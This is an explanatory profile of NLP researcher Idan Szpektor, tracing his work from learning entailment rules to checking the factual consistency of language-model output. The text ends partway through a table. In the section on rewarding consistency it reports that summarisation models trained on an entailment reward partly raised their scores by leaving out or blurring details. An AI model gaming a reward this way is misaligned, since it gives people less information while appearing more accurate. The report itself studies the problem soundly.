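# Idan Szpektor: from textual entailment to the factual accuracy of language models

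## Who is Idan Szpektor, and what does he do at Google?

Idan Szpektor is an Israeli computer scientist who works on natural language processing, which aims to get computers to read and write human language. According to his home page, he is a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research. He leads work there on text and multimodal grounding (tying a model's output to a source, such as a text, picture or video), factuality and consistency, multilinguality, and reinforcement learning for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.

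The home page gave that job title in February 2026. Later evidence from that year shows his employer but not his title. A paper from April 2026 lists Google Research beside his name, and his Google Research staff page, *Idan Szpektor*, still listed his papers in November 2026.

His joint papers range widely. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that adding only 40 examples in other languages to an English training set made a model substantially better at following instructions across languages, including languages absent from those examples. In *RefVNLI*, Slobodkin, Taitelbaum and colleagues (2025) built a tool that scores whether a generated picture matches its description and preserves the look of a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a reference photo. Szpektor is also credited on *Gemini 2.5*,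 Comanici, Bieber and colleagues' technical report on one generation of Google's models, but the long list of names doesn't show what he contributed.

### Career

Szpektor earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Tel Aviv University in 1997 and a master's in natural language processing there in 2005. Ido Dagan and Yossi Matias supervised his master's thesis on learning inference relations from web text. Dagan then supervised his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University, which he finished in 2009. Szpektor now works for Google Research. Matias heads it and is a vice president of Google, according to Google Research's *Yossi Matias*.

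He spent seven years as a research scientist at Yahoo Research. An older version of his home page places him at Yahoo's Haifa laboratory and also lists search technologies, text mining and social networks among his interests.

It is less clear when he moved to Google, though dblp's bibliography, *Idan Szpektor*, narrows the date. In May 2016 he and two co-authors released the Yahoo Query Treebank data set. dblp lists nothing by him for 2017 and one paper for 2018, on ranking personal photos, written partly with co-authors from his earlier Yahoo papers. By March 2019 he was publishing with Matias and with Avinatan Hassidim, also of Google. He therefore probably moved between mid-2016 and early 2019. The older home page has no entry later than 2010 and already places him at Yahoo, and seven years there from about 2010 would end around 2017, which fits that range. But co-authors are only indirect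 evidence of an employer, and papers often come out a year or more after the work.

### The basic concepts

Textual entailment runs through his career. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. The Azrieli Foundation, in a profile of his sometime co-author Jonathan Berant, gives the example that if Amazon acquires MGM Studios, then Amazon owns MGM Studios. Entailment is directional. "Owns" does not entail "acquired", because a company can own a studio it founded. The definition does not require logical proof. From "the dog is asleep on the sofa", most readers would conclude that the dog is indoors, although the sofa could be on a porch. Detecting entailment automatically is also called natural language inference (NLI).

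A generated text is factually consistent if it agrees with a given source, and factual if it agrees with the world. If a newspaper article wrongly says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, a summary that repeats the date is consistent with the article but false. Correcting the date to 1932 makes the summary factual but inconsistent with the article. Entailment can be used to check consistency directly, by asking whether the article entails the summary. It helps with factuality only if a correct source is supplied.

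A hallucination is roughly a false or unsupported statement by a language model, but usage varies. Aharoni (2021), in the abstract of the talk *Measuring Factuality in Text Generation*, used the word for text inconsistent with the input it relies on. By that usage, the summary with the correct year, 1932, contains a hallucination. When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source text to compare with, so the word usually means a false statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

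A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are the model's internal representations. Users see only the text the model writes, but researchers with access to the model can also take the vectors from the point where it wrote "Sydney", collect the corresponding vectors from thousands of other answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them which answers are right. If the probe beats guessing on new questions, the vectors carry information about correctness that the wording of the answers may not show. Much of Szpektor's recent joint work measures how much more of this information the vectors carry than the answers show.

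### Collaborators

Nearly all of his papers are joint. Six people stand for the main stretches of the work.

| Collaborator | Institution during the joint work | Joint papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ido Dagan | Bar-Ilan University | 2004–2015, and again from 2024 | Rules of entailment; later, locating factual errors in generated text |
| Yoelle Maarek | Yahoo Research | 2011–2013 | Web search and the question site Yahoo Answers |
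| Roi Reichart | Technion | From 2016 | Parsing search queries; hallucination and hidden knowledge |
| Roee Aharoni | Google Research | From 2021 | Factual consistency; multilingual models |
| Jonathan Herzig | Google Research | From 2022 | Factual consistency, hallucination, latent reasoning |
| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion | From 2024 | Hallucination and internal representations |

Herzig was still at Google Research in February 2026, and Google Research's *Roee Aharoni* describes Aharoni as a research scientist at Google Tel Aviv. Reichart was still advising at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, in July 2026, when his doctoral student Zorik Gekhman gave a thesis seminar there titled *Understanding Hallucinations in LLMs Through Hypothesis-Driven Research*. Gekhman is the first author of several papers that Szpektor wrote with Reichart, Aharoni and Herzig. Much of Szpektor's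 work at Google was similarly led by a student or intern, with Szpektor among the senior authors.

Counting shared papers is a poor way to rank these people. Idan Szpektor's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive for computational linguistics, leaves out the work with Maarek because it appeared at conferences on the web, search and data mining. The page also lists twice TRUE, a 2022 comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, because it appeared at both a workshop and a conference.

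### Recent work: local bias and latent reasoning

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests which country's answer 32 models give when the user does not name a country. Its test set, LocQA, contains questions with a definite answer that depends on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" The only hint is the language of the question, which is often a weak one because someone who asks in French may live in France, Haiti or Mali. The team wrote 44 questions, had annotators translate them into 12 languages, and collected answers for 49 locales, aiming for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively. The resulting set has 2,156 question-answer pairs.

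Some local answers happen to coincide with the American one. The legal drinking age in the data is 21 for Indonesia as well as for the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. The measure of bias toward the United States therefore subtracts coincidence:

US bias = (share of questions where the response contains the US answer) − (share expected from local answers that equal the US answer)

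The team computed this for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. Across all models, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

The 0.24 figure makes the problem sound worse than it is for the person asking. A response counts as biased if the American answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that lists the rules of several countries is counted even if it puts the local one first. The most common pattern was similarly mild, with the model giving a correct local answer and adding the American one unnecessarily in 17.5% of responses. In another 8.7%, it favoured the option that matched the American answer when several countries were possible. The responses most likely to mislead were the 6.5% in which it replaced the local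 answer with the American one.

For languages that several countries share, Mor-Lan and colleagues also divided the number of times each country's answer came up by the number expected from the data. A ratio above 1 means over-representation. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina had ratios above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were below 1. In English, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were under-represented relative to the United States. Population explains much of the pattern but not all of it, since France and Spain also have high ratios.

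The most practically important finding concerns instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuned models showed less bias among countries that share a language than untuned ones, but significantly more bias toward the United States. The team suspects that current training gives up local nuance for safe uniformity. They may be right, but a tuned model that merely lists more alternatives would also score higher on this measure, so the comparison does not show how much its assumptions have changed.

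Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers. It agreed with human judges on 92% of 80 sampled judgments, and a second automatic judge ranked the models almost identically for US bias. Each model answered only 44 questions per language, once each, so the average over all languages is more reliable than the result for any one language.

Szpektor's other recent research direction is latent reasoning, which aims to reduce the time language models take to reason. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain of thought, but writing each step takes time. Latent reasoning moves the steps into the model's internal representations. One earlier method, Coconut, did this by replacing the words with vectors. Nobody knows in advance what the right vector for a step is, so training has to work backward from the final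 answer through all the steps in turn, which is slow.

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, keep the steps in words but have the model produce them while it is still reading the question. Take their example of a coin that starts as heads, which Alice flips and then Bob flips. The method works as follows:

1. It cuts the question into short chunks of tokens, and the model reads the first chunk.
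2. A small added module takes the vectors from a late layer and writes a brief thought, such as "tails" after Alice's flip. If there is nothing to infer yet, the thought is empty.
3. Another module compresses the thought into a block of numbers of fixed size.
4. The model adds that block to the vectors of the next chunk near its first layer, so that it reads "Bob flips" with "tails" already mixed in.

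The thoughts are not added to the model's context, so they don't lengthen it. Because they are words, the team could prepare correct ones in advance, using a stronger model or a simple program to mark the earliest point in each question where a step can be inferred. Training can then process every chunk at once. When the model is in use, the procedure first assumes that all the thoughts are empty, finds the earliest chunk where that is wrong, and starts again from there. A question with three non-empty thoughts takes four rounds.

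The results are mixed. The team trained small models on sequences of at most 10 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 100. The new method got 98% right and ordinary chain of thought 12%. Guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%, which suggests that the chain-of-thought model often failed to reach a usable answer on the longer sequences. On questions that require joining two facts, the methods tied at about 55% in one version of the test and 43% in the other, and the new one was roughly 1.2 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new method scored 42%, against 34% for a model without any steps and about 61% for chain of thought. It ran 2.7 times as fast as chain of thought, but that is a large loss of accuracy for the gain in speed. All the experiments used models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and Amos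 and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off improves with size.

### The public record

Szpektor's public record consists of papers and a much smaller number of talks. Through 2025, dblp lists 70 conference papers, five journal articles and 51 preprints, though many of the preprints are early versions of conference papers. The talks listed on his older home page run from 2004 to 2010 and are technical. In 2006 he spoke on textual entailment at Microsoft Research, Stanford, Harvard and other places, and in 2010 he gave a tutorial on it at NAACL, a large conference in the field. He also helped to organise the second Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a shared competition, in 2006, and workshops on web question answering in 2015 and 2016.

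Searches for his name in English and in two Hebrew spellings found no interview, essay or statement by him on AI risk or governance. The Hebrew searches returned mostly generic pages, so finding nothing there is weak evidence that none exist. The closest he has to a safety publication is ManagerBench, a 2025 technical paper with Herzig, Belinkov and three others on how language models that act autonomously trade off safety against completing their tasks. He has published no separate commentary on it.

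## What did he work on before large language models?

Szpektor's early research dealt with a practical problem in question answering. Documents often word the answer differently from the question. *Scaling Web-based Acquisition of Entailment Relations*, a 2004 paper by Szpektor, Tanev and colleagues, uses the example "Who owns Overture?" Suppose the only relevant sentence in a collection is "Yahoo acquired Overture." A program that searches for "owns" would miss it. With the entailment rule that "X acquired Y" implies "X owns Y", the program can answer "Yahoo".

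Anyone could write that rule by hand, but the team estimated that a broad subject area would need a few hundred thousand such rules, so they wanted to learn them automatically. Other researchers had already noticed that "Yahoo bought Overture" and "Yahoo acquired Overture" contain the same two names, which suggests that "X buy Y" and "X acquire Y" are related in meaning. Earlier methods that used this clue on the web needed a person to supply a starting pair for every meaning, such as Mozart and 1756 for "X born in Y". The 2004 method, from Szpektor's master's years, needed only a list of verbs.

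### Learning rules from the web

The method, TE/ASE, has two phases. Anchor set extraction (ASE) finds word pairs that typically go with a verb, and template extraction (TE) finds other ways of connecting those pairs. For "prevent", it works like this:

1. It turns the verb into the template "X prevent Y", with a subject and an object as the slots.
2. It searches the web for sentences with "prevent", analyses their grammar and keeps those that fill both slots. It then picks out phrases that are unusually common in these sentences, such as "patient" and "American Dental Association", and searches again with each of them added.
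3. It collects the words that fill the slots. "Antibiotics in pregnancy prevent miscarriage" gives "antibiotics" and "miscarriage". It can also add a third phrase from the sentence, here "pregnancy", to make the set more specific.
4. It discards pairs that are unlikely to be informative.
5. It searches the web for the surviving pairs without requiring the verb. The pair "aspirin" and "heart attack" leads to the sentence "Aspirin stops heart attack?"
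6. It puts X and Y back in place of the pair and extracts the structure that several sentences share, in this case "X stop Y".

The fourth step does much of the work, because nobody has checked the pairs by hand. A pair has to appear on between 100 and 100,000 web pages, and the method also estimates how closely it is tied to the verb:

share = (pages with the pair and "prevent") / (pages with the pair)

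It keeps pairs with a share between 0.066 and 0.666. If 10,000 pages mentioned aspirin and heart attacks and 3,000 of them also contained "prevent", the share would be 0.3 and the pair would be kept. A very low share suggests that the words appeared together by chance, while a very high one often means that they form a stock phrase with the verb, so searching for the pair would mostly return the same wording.

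In its last step, the method determines how much of a sentence belongs to the template. If one sentence has the form "X stops Y" and another "X stops Y by absorbing" something, the method keeps "X stop Y", the longest pattern that fits both. It ranks the resulting templates by the number of different pairs they occurred with.

Some of the results might not occur to a person compiling rules. For "prevent", the method found "X reduces Y" and "X provides protection against Y", but also "X a day keeps Y away". For "acquire", it found "Y shareholders approve X buyout".

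The team tested it on 53 verbs, chosen at random from the 1,000 most frequent in a collection of Reuters news. Three judges assessed the 752 templates it produced. On average, 44% of a verb's templates were correct, or about 5.5 per verb, and 46 of the 53 verbs had at least one correct template. The 44% weights each verb equally; across all templates, the judges accepted 283, 313 and 295, or a little under 40% overall. Searching more widely seemed to help. For ten of the less frequent verbs, raising the limit from 30 anchor sets to 50 increased the yield from 3 correct templates per verb to 6.5, and precision from 45% to 60%.

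The standard for "correct" was generous, however. A template counted as correct if entailment held in at least one direction, in some context that wasn't bizarre. Szpektor and colleagues acknowledged that the method did not learn which template entailed the other, or in which contexts the rule was valid. A program that answers questions needs both pieces of information. For example, acquiring something entails owning it but not the reverse, and "acquire" does not mean "buy" when students acquire a language.

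The method later became known as TEASE. According to ACL Wiki's *TEASE*, Szpektor created a public collection of its output for 136 input templates, still without the direction of entailment. While Szpektor was at Yahoo, he, Tanev and colleagues (2013) returned to the method in a journal article, *Unsupervised acquisition of entailment relations from the Web*. They reported that it performed similarly to a leading method that learned from a fixed collection of text, with the advantage that the web covers many subjects at no extra effort.

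### Judging whether an inference is correct

Rule learning is hard to improve without an agreed way to judge which inferences are right. The Recognising Textual Entailment challenges provided one for pairs of texts. The organisers published pairs of a text and a hypothesis, and competing programs had to decide whether the text entailed the hypothesis.

Bar-Haim (2005), in *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge*, gives the example of a text reporting that Yoko Ono unveiled a statue of "her late husband, John Lennon". This entails that she is Lennon's widow, although the word "widow" never appears. In another example, a health official stresses that something "is not a confirmed case of rabies". The text does not entail the hypothesis "A case of rabies was confirmed", even though it contains nearly all the hypothesis's words, so a program that only counts shared words would get it wrong.

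Szpektor was one of three organisers at Bar-Ilan University, which coordinated the second challenge with institutions in Italy and the United States. The development set had 800 pairs, divided equally among question answering, web search, information extraction (pulling specified facts out of text) and summarisation. The organisers based most of the pairs on the output of real systems, including their failures. The challenge drew 23 submissions, up from 17 the year before. Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues (2006) reported in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* that the best results were considerably higher than the previous year's. The data had also changed, so better programs may not explain the whole difference.

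Rules are harder to judge than pairs of texts, because a rule has no context of its own. Szpektor, Shnarch and Dagan (2007), in *Instance-based Evaluation of Entailment Rule Acquisition*, describe a judge who rejected the rule "X observe Y" entails "X celebrate Y" because religious holidays did not come to mind. Their solution was to show judges up to 15 real sentences for each rule and ask three questions about each sentence, in order:

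1. Does the sentence entail the left side of the rule, with its slots filled in? "He didn't clarify his position" does not entail that he clarified it, so the judges ignore that sentence.
2. Is the right side a likely phrase in English? Applying "X lose Y" entails "X surrender Y" to a sentence about bread losing its subsidy produces bread that surrenders a subsidy. The context is therefore probably irrelevant to the rule.
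3. Does the sentence entail the right side?

A rule counts as correct if the answer to the third question is yes for at least 80% of its sentences. The team calculated this percentage both without the irrelevant contexts and with them counted as failures. The result in a real application should fall between the two, since a question about which companies IBM bought will rarely lead to sentences about learning languages.

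Two judges assessed the same 100 rules, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.68 or 0.74, depending on the calculation. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the team had judges look at rules without sentences, they could not get kappa to 0.6.

The team then used the procedure to compare TEASE with DIRT, an earlier method by Dekang Lin and Patrick Pantel. DIRT works on a fixed collection of text and compares the fillers of each slot separately. The judges assessed 646 rules for 30 verbs.

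| Measure | DIRT | TEASE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules, leaving out irrelevant contexts | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Correct rules, counting irrelevant contexts as failures | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| Templates correct in at least one direction, leaving out irrelevant contexts | 44% | 38% |
| Estimated correct rules per verb, leaving out irrelevant contexts | 33.5 | 40.3 |

The two methods were about equally accurate, but only about 15% of the correct templates came from both, which is a good reason to use them together. TEASE's results were lower than the 44% of 2004. The figures are not strictly comparable because the verbs and the procedure differed, but most of TEASE's rules failed when judges had to apply them in a specific direction to real sentences.

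The results also showed that both gaps mattered. Only 20% to 25% of the correct templates worked in both directions, so a program that treated every learned pair as interchangeable would often draw inferences in the wrong direction. In 28% of the sentences that entailed the left side, the context was irrelevant to the rule.

### Direction and context

*Learning Entailment Rules for Unary Templates* (Szpektor and Dagan, 2008), part of Szpektor's doctoral work, addressed the direction of entailment. A unary template has one slot, as in "X take a nap" entails "X sleep". Most earlier methods learned only rules with two slots, which don't work for verbs that take no object or sentences that leave out a participant. For example, "The acquisition of TCA was successful" doesn't name the buyer.

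The method compares the words that fill the slot of each template in a large collection of news. Each filler has a weight, the logarithm of how much likelier it is to occur with that template than in general. One existing measure, Lin similarity, is the same in both directions:

Lin(l, r) = (weight of shared fillers in l + weight of shared fillers in r) / (total weight in l + total weight in r)

Here l is the template that should entail and r the one that should follow from it. Lin similarity tends to reward templates that are merely related, such as "kill X" and "injure X". A second measure does depend on direction:

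Precision(l, r) = weight of shared fillers in l / total weight in l

The idea is that if napping entails sleeping, nearly everything that naps should also turn up in the text as something that sleeps. But this measure favours rare templates, because a template seen with only a few fillers can easily share all of them by accident. Szpektor and Dagan therefore combined the two in a measure that they named Balanced-Inclusion:

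BInc(l, r) = √(Lin(l, r) × Precision(l, r))

Take an invented case in which every weight is 1. "X nap" occurs with "baby" and "cat", while "X sleep" occurs with those two and six other words. Lin similarity is (2 + 2) / (2 + 8) = 0.4 whichever way round the templates go. Precision is 2/2 = 1 from napping to sleeping, but 2/8 = 0.25 from sleeping to napping. The scores are:

- "X nap" entails "X sleep": √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63
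- "X sleep" entails "X nap": √(0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.32

A rare template, "X teethe", might occur only with "baby". Its precision for "X sleep" is also 1, even though teething doesn't imply sleeping. Its Lin similarity is only 2/9, which lowers the combined score to about 0.47. The false rule now ranks below the one about napping, but its score is still fairly high, so the measure reduces the problem with rare templates but doesn't remove it.

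Szpektor and Dagan tested the learned rules by using them to find the participants in 26 types of event, such as injuries and lawsuits, in an annotated collection of texts. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of extracted participants that are right with the share of all participants found. Every unary method beat DIRT's two-slot rules. Balanced-Inclusion was the only one that improved F1 over using no rules, and it did best with the top 20 rules for each target template. The other unary methods found more participants but also extracted so many wrong ones that F1 fell.

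That is a modest success, since the comparison was only with searching for the event words themselves. Of 200 wrong extractions they examined, incorrect rules caused 39% and unsuitable contexts 27%. One learned rule was that "slam X" entails "attack X", which is reasonable when X is a politician but not when X is a ball.

Contextual Preferences, a framework that Szpektor, Dagan, Roy Bar-Haim and Jacob Goldberger presented in 2008, addressed errors of this kind. It applies a rule only if the context fits as well as the wording. In the example, the program would have to check that whatever fills X is the sort of thing people attack. The tests of Balanced-Inclusion did not include such a check, and Szpektor and Dagan listed context matching as future work. After moving to Yahoo, Szpektor helped to develop the framework further. *Classification-based Contextual Preferences*, by Mirkin, Dagan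 and colleagues, turned the check into a classification task and tested it on sorting texts into categories by the categories' names.

### Search queries and Yahoo Answers

At Yahoo, Szpektor applied templates to search queries. Search engines suggest a next query based on what other people searched for after the same query, but many queries are too rare to have much, if any, such history. Szpektor, Gionis and Maarek (2011) give the example of "Montezuma surf". The program recognises Montezuma as a city, and people who search for a city's name and "surf" often go on to search for the same city and "beach". Using the rule "<city> surf → <city> beach", the search engine can suggest "Montezuma beach" even if nobody has ever made those two searches in the same session.

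This rule has the same form as an entailment rule, with a slot whose filler stays the same on both sides, but it predicts what a person is likely to want next. Surfing in a place doesn't entail a later search for its beach. The slot also accepts only cities. In the experiments, templates increased the share of queries with a suggestion by a relative 24% without a loss of quality. Of the 95 million queries in the team's records, 36% had no recorded follow-up, and templates produced at least one suggestion for 98% of those.

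His other work at Yahoo concerned Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions. In *Learning from the past*, Shtok, Dror and colleagues (2012) reused old answers for new questions, so that askers might not have to wait for a reply. Better search cannot help when nobody has published what a searcher is looking for, so in *From Query to Question in One Click*, Dror, Maarek and colleagues proposed turning the search engine query into a question for other people to answer.

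The site also needed people willing to answer. Szpektor, Maarek and Pelleg (2013), in *When Relevance is not Enough*, built a system that recommended open questions to them. It served all users, while most earlier systems looked for experts, because the least experienced users of Yahoo Answers wrote almost a third of its answers. The system built each user's profile from the topics, words and categories of the questions they had answered, beginning with their first answer, and gave older answers less weight to allow for changing tastes.

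Matching questions to the profile meant that someone who mostly answered questions about baseball and occasionally about fast food would see only baseball questions, because there were always enough of them to fill the list. The system therefore ran several searches, each restricted to one of the person's interests, and mixed the results. Some of the topics it had learned automatically were not useful as interests, such as one made up of dates and another of slang like "wanna" and "gonna". The team trained a classifier to recognise such topics so that the system would choose them less often.

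They tested the recommendations on the live site from 1 to 15 October 2012, with a random sample of users in the United States. The control group saw the usual site, and the others had an extra tab with recommended questions. Each person stayed in the same group throughout.

| Group | Users | Recommendations | Number of answers compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25,093 | None | – |
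| Relevance | 5,359 | Closest matches to the profile | Lower |
| Freshness | 46,228 | 50% recent questions, 20% chosen for variety | 4% higher, not statistically significant |
| Diversity | 42,041 | 20% recent questions, 50% chosen for variety | 17% higher |

Recommending questions by relevance alone was worse than recommending none. Users complained on the site's blog that they did not want to answer questions that were four days old. Nobody complained about a lack of variety, yet variety made a larger difference than newer questions did. People in the diversity group also spent 10% more time on the site each day.

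The tab's novelty probably doesn't explain the result, because the relevance group had the new tab too and answered less. The diversity group also gave 12% more answers than the freshness group, which saw the same tab, a highly significant difference. It is harder to tell from the experiment how much variety and freshness each contribute, because both groups received some of each, and no group received variety without recent questions. The team chose the version with more variety, and by the time they published the results the algorithm was running on Yahoo Answers.

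## How has he used entailment to check machine-written text?

At Google, Szpektor and his co-authors checked computer-generated text against its source by testing whether the source entails the generated sentence.

In an invented example, an article reads "The council voted on Monday to close the Mill Road library because repairs had become too expensive." A program summarises it as "The council voted to close the Mill Road library, which opened in 1962." The article supports the vote and the closure but gives no opening date, so it doesn't entail the summary. One unsupported detail makes the whole sentence fail, even if the library did open in 1962. The summary can leave out Monday and the repairs because it doesn't have to entail the article.

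An entailment model, which learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled, should detect the date. But most of those texts are single sentences, and models trained on them did not at first work well on real chatbot replies and news articles.

### Checking a reply with questions

Honovich's team split the problem into smaller comparisons. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, wanted to check chatbots that base their replies on a passage from Wikipedia. One chatbot wrote that "coffee is very acidic", although its source called coffee slightly acidic. The method handles such a reply as follows:

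1. It picks out names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee".
2. One model writes a question that has the phrase as its answer, here "What is very acidic?"
3. Another model answers the question from the reply. If the answer isn't the original phrase, the method discards the question. It also discards questions about "I" or "you", which usually concern opinions.
4. The same model looks for an answer in the source. It finds nothing there that is very acidic, so the question scores 0.
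5. When the source does contain an answer, the method compares it with the phrase from the reply. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise an entailment model compares them, so that "Los Angeles" in the source can support "LA" in the reply. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0, while unclear cases get a score for shared words.
6. The reply's score is the average over all its questions.

Three of the authors labelled 1,088 replies from two chatbots, looking for inconsistent ones that sounded clear and coherent. With a cut-off of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly. Comparing the answers only by shared words gave 73.1%, and testing directly whether the source entailed the reply gave 65.3%. The team had not tuned the cut-off, so these figures may understate how well the methods can perform.

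The questions also show why a reply failed, which a single entailment score does not. But small talk caused false alarms. When a chatbot wrote that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue, one of the questions was "What is purple?" The answer from the reply was "my favorite color", which did not match the source.

### Comparing the checkers

By then, researchers had proposed many ways to check consistency, but had usually tested each on a single task. In *TRUE* (2022), Honovich, Szpektor and eight colleagues compared 12 methods on 11 existing datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking. They converted all the human labels to yes or no.

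Researchers had often tested whether a method ranked whole systems in the same order as people did. A method can pass that test and still be poor at spotting individual bad summaries. *TRUE* therefore measures performance text by text, using AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Suppose two consistent texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two inconsistent ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a consistent text with an inconsistent one, and only 0.6 against 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75.

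| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.638 |
| Similarity of word vectors (BERTScore) | 0.714 |
| Q² | 0.807 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | 0.814 |
| Entailment, whole text at once | 0.815 |
| Average of the three methods above | 0.860 |

These averages cover nine datasets, because one of the methods had trained on material from the other two.

Direct entailment now performed about as well as Q² overall, although Q² still scored higher on the chatbot replies from 2021 (0.809 against 0.727). Model size was probably one reason direct entailment had improved. Both methods used models with 11 billion parameters, and replacing the entailment model with a much smaller one lowered its average score from 0.815 to 0.768. Combining methods improved the results, which suggests that they tend to make different mistakes. All three methods missed some errors, such as a generated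 text that called "philately" French when its source explained that it is the English version of a French word.

### Training a smaller checker

Summaries remained difficult for entailment models, partly because articles are much longer than the texts in the models' training data. Other researchers had made extra training examples by altering human-written summaries, but the alterations didn't always create an error. For example, one program changed a summary to say that a fire truck was swallowed by water instead of a sinkhole, which was still true because the sinkhole was full of water.

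Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used real mistakes made by summarisation models. They trained five models of different sizes to summarise news, ran them on a large collection of articles, and had a 540-billion-parameter model label each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced 1.4 million examples. The large model labelled 68% of the smallest summariser's output inconsistent and 14% of the largest summariser's, so the data contained both crude and subtle errors.

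The team then trained a model with 11 billion parameters on these examples and on ordinary entailment data. Its average AUC on the five summarisation datasets in *TRUE* was 0.878, compared with 0.827 without the new examples. It also beat the larger model that had supplied the labels, which scored 0.849. The smaller model had the advantage of training specifically for this task and on this kind of text.

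Both the realistic summaries and the better labels helped. In a smaller experiment, training on altered human summaries gave an AUC of 0.808, and relabeling those summaries with the large model raised it to 0.853. Training on model-written summaries gave 0.855 with deliberately worsened labels and 0.864 with the large model's labels.

Specialists checked 100 of the labels and found 89 correct. Of the 50 summaries that the large model had labeled consistent, 10 contained errors, while only one of the 50 it had labeled inconsistent was consistent. A checker trained on such labels may learn to be too lenient.

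### Rewarding consistency

A checker can also help train summarisation models. Many models of the time learned from XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. These sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with such a model and trained it further by rewarding entailment. Over a whole summary, the reward is:

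reward = (1 − α) × log(P) − α × log(R)

P is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary. R is the new model's probability of writing that summary divided by the original model's. α sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original.

In the library example, suppose that P is 0.1 with the opening date and 0.9 without it. The natural logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.1, so at α = 0.1, dropping the date improves the first part of the reward by 0.9 × 2.2, or about 2. But dropping any detail the entailment model is unsure about also improves it. "The council voted" would be a very safe summary but almost useless. The second part of the formula discourages such summaries, because the original model would rarely write anything so bare, so R would be large.

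Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles, three raters to each. "Salient" means roughly that a summary concentrates on what matters.

| Summary | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Held closer to the original (α = 0.2) | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Held less closely (α = 0.1) | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |
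| BBC opening sentence | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – |

The version with more freedom did best on all three ratings, but it also used a different sampling setting, so α may not explain the whole difference. Its summaries were 18% shorter than the original model's. Part of the gain in consistency came from giving less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the version with less freedom in which the entailment verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the summary had lost a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter that explained two arrests. In another 13, it had become vaguer. One summary, for example, now said only that astronauts were back on Earth, not that they had "landed in Florida". The smallest model they tried left out much more, earning its reward with summaries half as long as the BBC's.

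The entailment model also accepted far more summaries than the human raters did. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the version with α = 0.1, while raters accepted 56.6%. For the original model, the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%, a gap of nearly the same size. Training the summarizer therefore doesn't seem to have made the entailment model much less reliable, but it could not remove errors that the entailment model missed. In a typical error, a summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article didn't mention his job. The team suspects that the entailment model sometimes relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

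### Locating the error

The reward applied to the summary as a whole, so it didn't show which words were at fault. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) addressed this with QASemConsistency in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. The journal version came out in 2026, according to Szpektor's ACL Anthology page.

The method splits a text into question-answer pairs, each linking an event to one participant or circumstance. It then checks whether the source entails each pair. In one of their examples, an article reported that a man with measles had died but that doctors did not yet know why. The summary described him as a man who died of measles. The method produces two pairs:

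- "Who died? A man", which the article supports
- "How someone died? From measles", which it does not

An older method that splits text into short claims keeps "The man died of measles" as one claim, so it isn't clear whether the death or the cause is wrong. Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?", which already assumes the error.

Crowd workers labelled 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and the answers of AI search engines, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.67 to 0.78). In an earlier study of news summaries, annotators who highlighted unsupported words had reached only 0.35. The finer division was often necessary, because for 27% of the verbs and event nouns the source supported some pairs but not others. It also helped people notice errors. The new annotators found fault with 10 of the 74 news summaries that the earlier ones had accepted in full, and on inspection 7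 of the 10 contained an error. In one, the United States had suspended talks to "broker" a cessation of hostilities in Syria, but the word in the article was "sustain".

In the automatic version, a program generates the pairs. Its F1 was about 76% for verbs and 72% for event nouns, so some pairs are missing or garbled before the checking begins.

Cattan and colleagues also tested how well existing models could judge the pairs. The table shows their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

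| Checker | Parameters | News summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
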